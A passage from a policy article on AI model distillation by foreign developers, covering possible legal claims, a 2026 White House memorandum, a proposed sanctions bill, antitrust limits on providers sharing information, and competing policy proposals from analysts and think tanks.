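| Breach of contract | Often, because many providers' terms forbid it |
| Copyright | No. Distillers don't copy the software, and AI text without enough human authorship has no copyright |
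| Patent | Poorly. Distillation doesn't in itself copy a patented method |
| Trade secrets | Doubtful. Anyone with an account can get ordinary answers |
| Computer fraud | Possibly, if distillers use false identities or get around a block |

The last claim depends on how the distiller got access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not to people who use an open part for a bad purpose. A customer who distils a model under his own name therefore probably breaks only his contract. If the provider closes his account and he returns under a false name, he may be committing a crime. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who got records from a public website by entering other people's credentials.

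CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that related payments could be money laundering. The large campaigns used thousands of fraudulent accounts, so they probably involved more than a breach of terms.

The trade-secret claim may have become stronger since Sokhansanj wrote in July. He said the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but there was no evidence that they could. In August, researchers showed that it was possible, and in September OpenAI described a campaign that had tried it. A provider that encrypts its model's reasoning has clearly tried to keep it secret, but it can't say the same of answers it sells to everyone. No court seems to have ruled on this.

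### The White House memorandum, the bills and the sanctions

The White House issued its memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on April 23, 2026. It is a policy statement, not an executive order or a regulation, and it came with no sanctions. According to The Next Web, federal departments are to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

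The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. It would require the State Department to assess distillation campaigns regularly and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would have to decide whether to add them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and the president could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, but it apparently hadn't become law by November 15, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December to add three other bills, all concerning chips or chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its supporters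 will have to reintroduce it.

Critics of the bill say that its definition of distillation relies too much on breach of terms of service, according to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies, and a provider could expand the conduct that leads to federal sanctions by changing its own terms at any time. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and protection for open-source development and safety research.

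The United States doesn't seem to have sanctioned anyone for distillation yet. In June, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

The U.S. government has twice used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. The first case, in February, concerned a Russian broker (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The engineer took the secrets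 as an employee, so we can learn little from the case about whether the law covers distillation. Steptoe reports that a week later, China proposed rules that would let it ban foreign companies accused of taking Chinese trade secrets from trading or investing there.

Putting a distiller on the Entity List might not end its access to American models. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't treat answering API requests as something it can control under export rules. The Remote Access Security Act might fill this gap. The House has passed it, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

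### How far can providers cooperate?

Antitrust law makes American providers cautious about working together, because rivals that agree on which customers to refuse may look like a cartel. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns. Congress turned this into an exemption in 2015. According to Sokhansanj, the exemption's latest extension ran only to September 30, 2026, while Congress considered a longer one.

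Signs of distillation don't clearly fall under the exemption, because distillers misuse a commercial service rather than plant malware. Another law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS wants the government to confirm that providers may exchange signs of distillation as long as they leave out the content of conversations.

Providers could look for matching suspicious prompts without sharing the text by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each prompt. Technology companies already do this to find copies of terrorist videos. But changing one word of a prompt changes an ordinary hash completely, so providers would need a kind that gives similar prompts similar hashes.

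### How hard should governments push?

Lambert fears that hasty policy would hurt the United States more than China. He agrees that providers should stop people from extracting hidden reasoning, but wants to call this jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation, because distillation is also a standard method that academics and small companies need. He expects Chinese companies to continue regardless of American law, while American companies obey it. He doesn't expect a literal ban on open models, but thinks vague legal risks or heavy paperwork could have much the same effect on small developers.

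IAPS replies that industry can't solve the problem alone. Detection changes little when the worst penalty is a closed account, and resellers profit from the traffic that providers want to stop. The Chinese military also uses DeepSeek's models, which makes distillation a matter for the government. IAPS admits that experts disagree about how much distillation helps, but recommends acting as a precaution. It wants officials to consider putting distillers on the Entity List and sanctioning them under the trade-secrets law, though it concedes that applying that law to distillation would be a novel interpretation.

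CNAS wants a presidential order that would first freeze resellers' assets and bar American companies from serving named Chinese developers, then impose broader sanctions on the developers if they didn't stop distilling. CNAS argues that distillation must be helping them, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't otherwise invest in it. This is weak evidence that the benefit is large, because even a modest gain could make distillation worthwhile if the risks are as small as IAPS says.

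CNAS's definition addresses part of Lambert's objection. It covers only large-scale extraction through unauthorised access for a foreign adversary, so an American university would have little to fear. But broad sanctions on Moonshot or DeepSeek could still make American companies afraid to use those labs' open-weight models, which is one of the outcomes Lambert most wants to avoid.

Sokhansanj would target fake accounts and stolen credentials rather than distillation itself. He supports information sharing, a narrow antitrust exemption and prosecutions for computer fraud, but opposes new property rights in a model's answers. He argues that AI companies, which trained their models on other people's writing, shouldn't get broad powers to stop others from learning from those models. He also wants a federal study of how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before the government does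 more. One reason for doubt, he notes, is that DeepSeek built one of China's strongest models despite apparently distilling Claude much less than Moonshot or MiniMax did. That example is weaker now that Anthropic has reported a far larger campaign by DeepSeek in July.

His approach is probably the best starting point, because it targets conduct that honest researchers don't need. It would miss a company that buys other people's conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime did, since the buyer needs no account. It would also miss a covert project that pays for its own account and asks for help with banned research, and stopping that project would take a law against the research itself.
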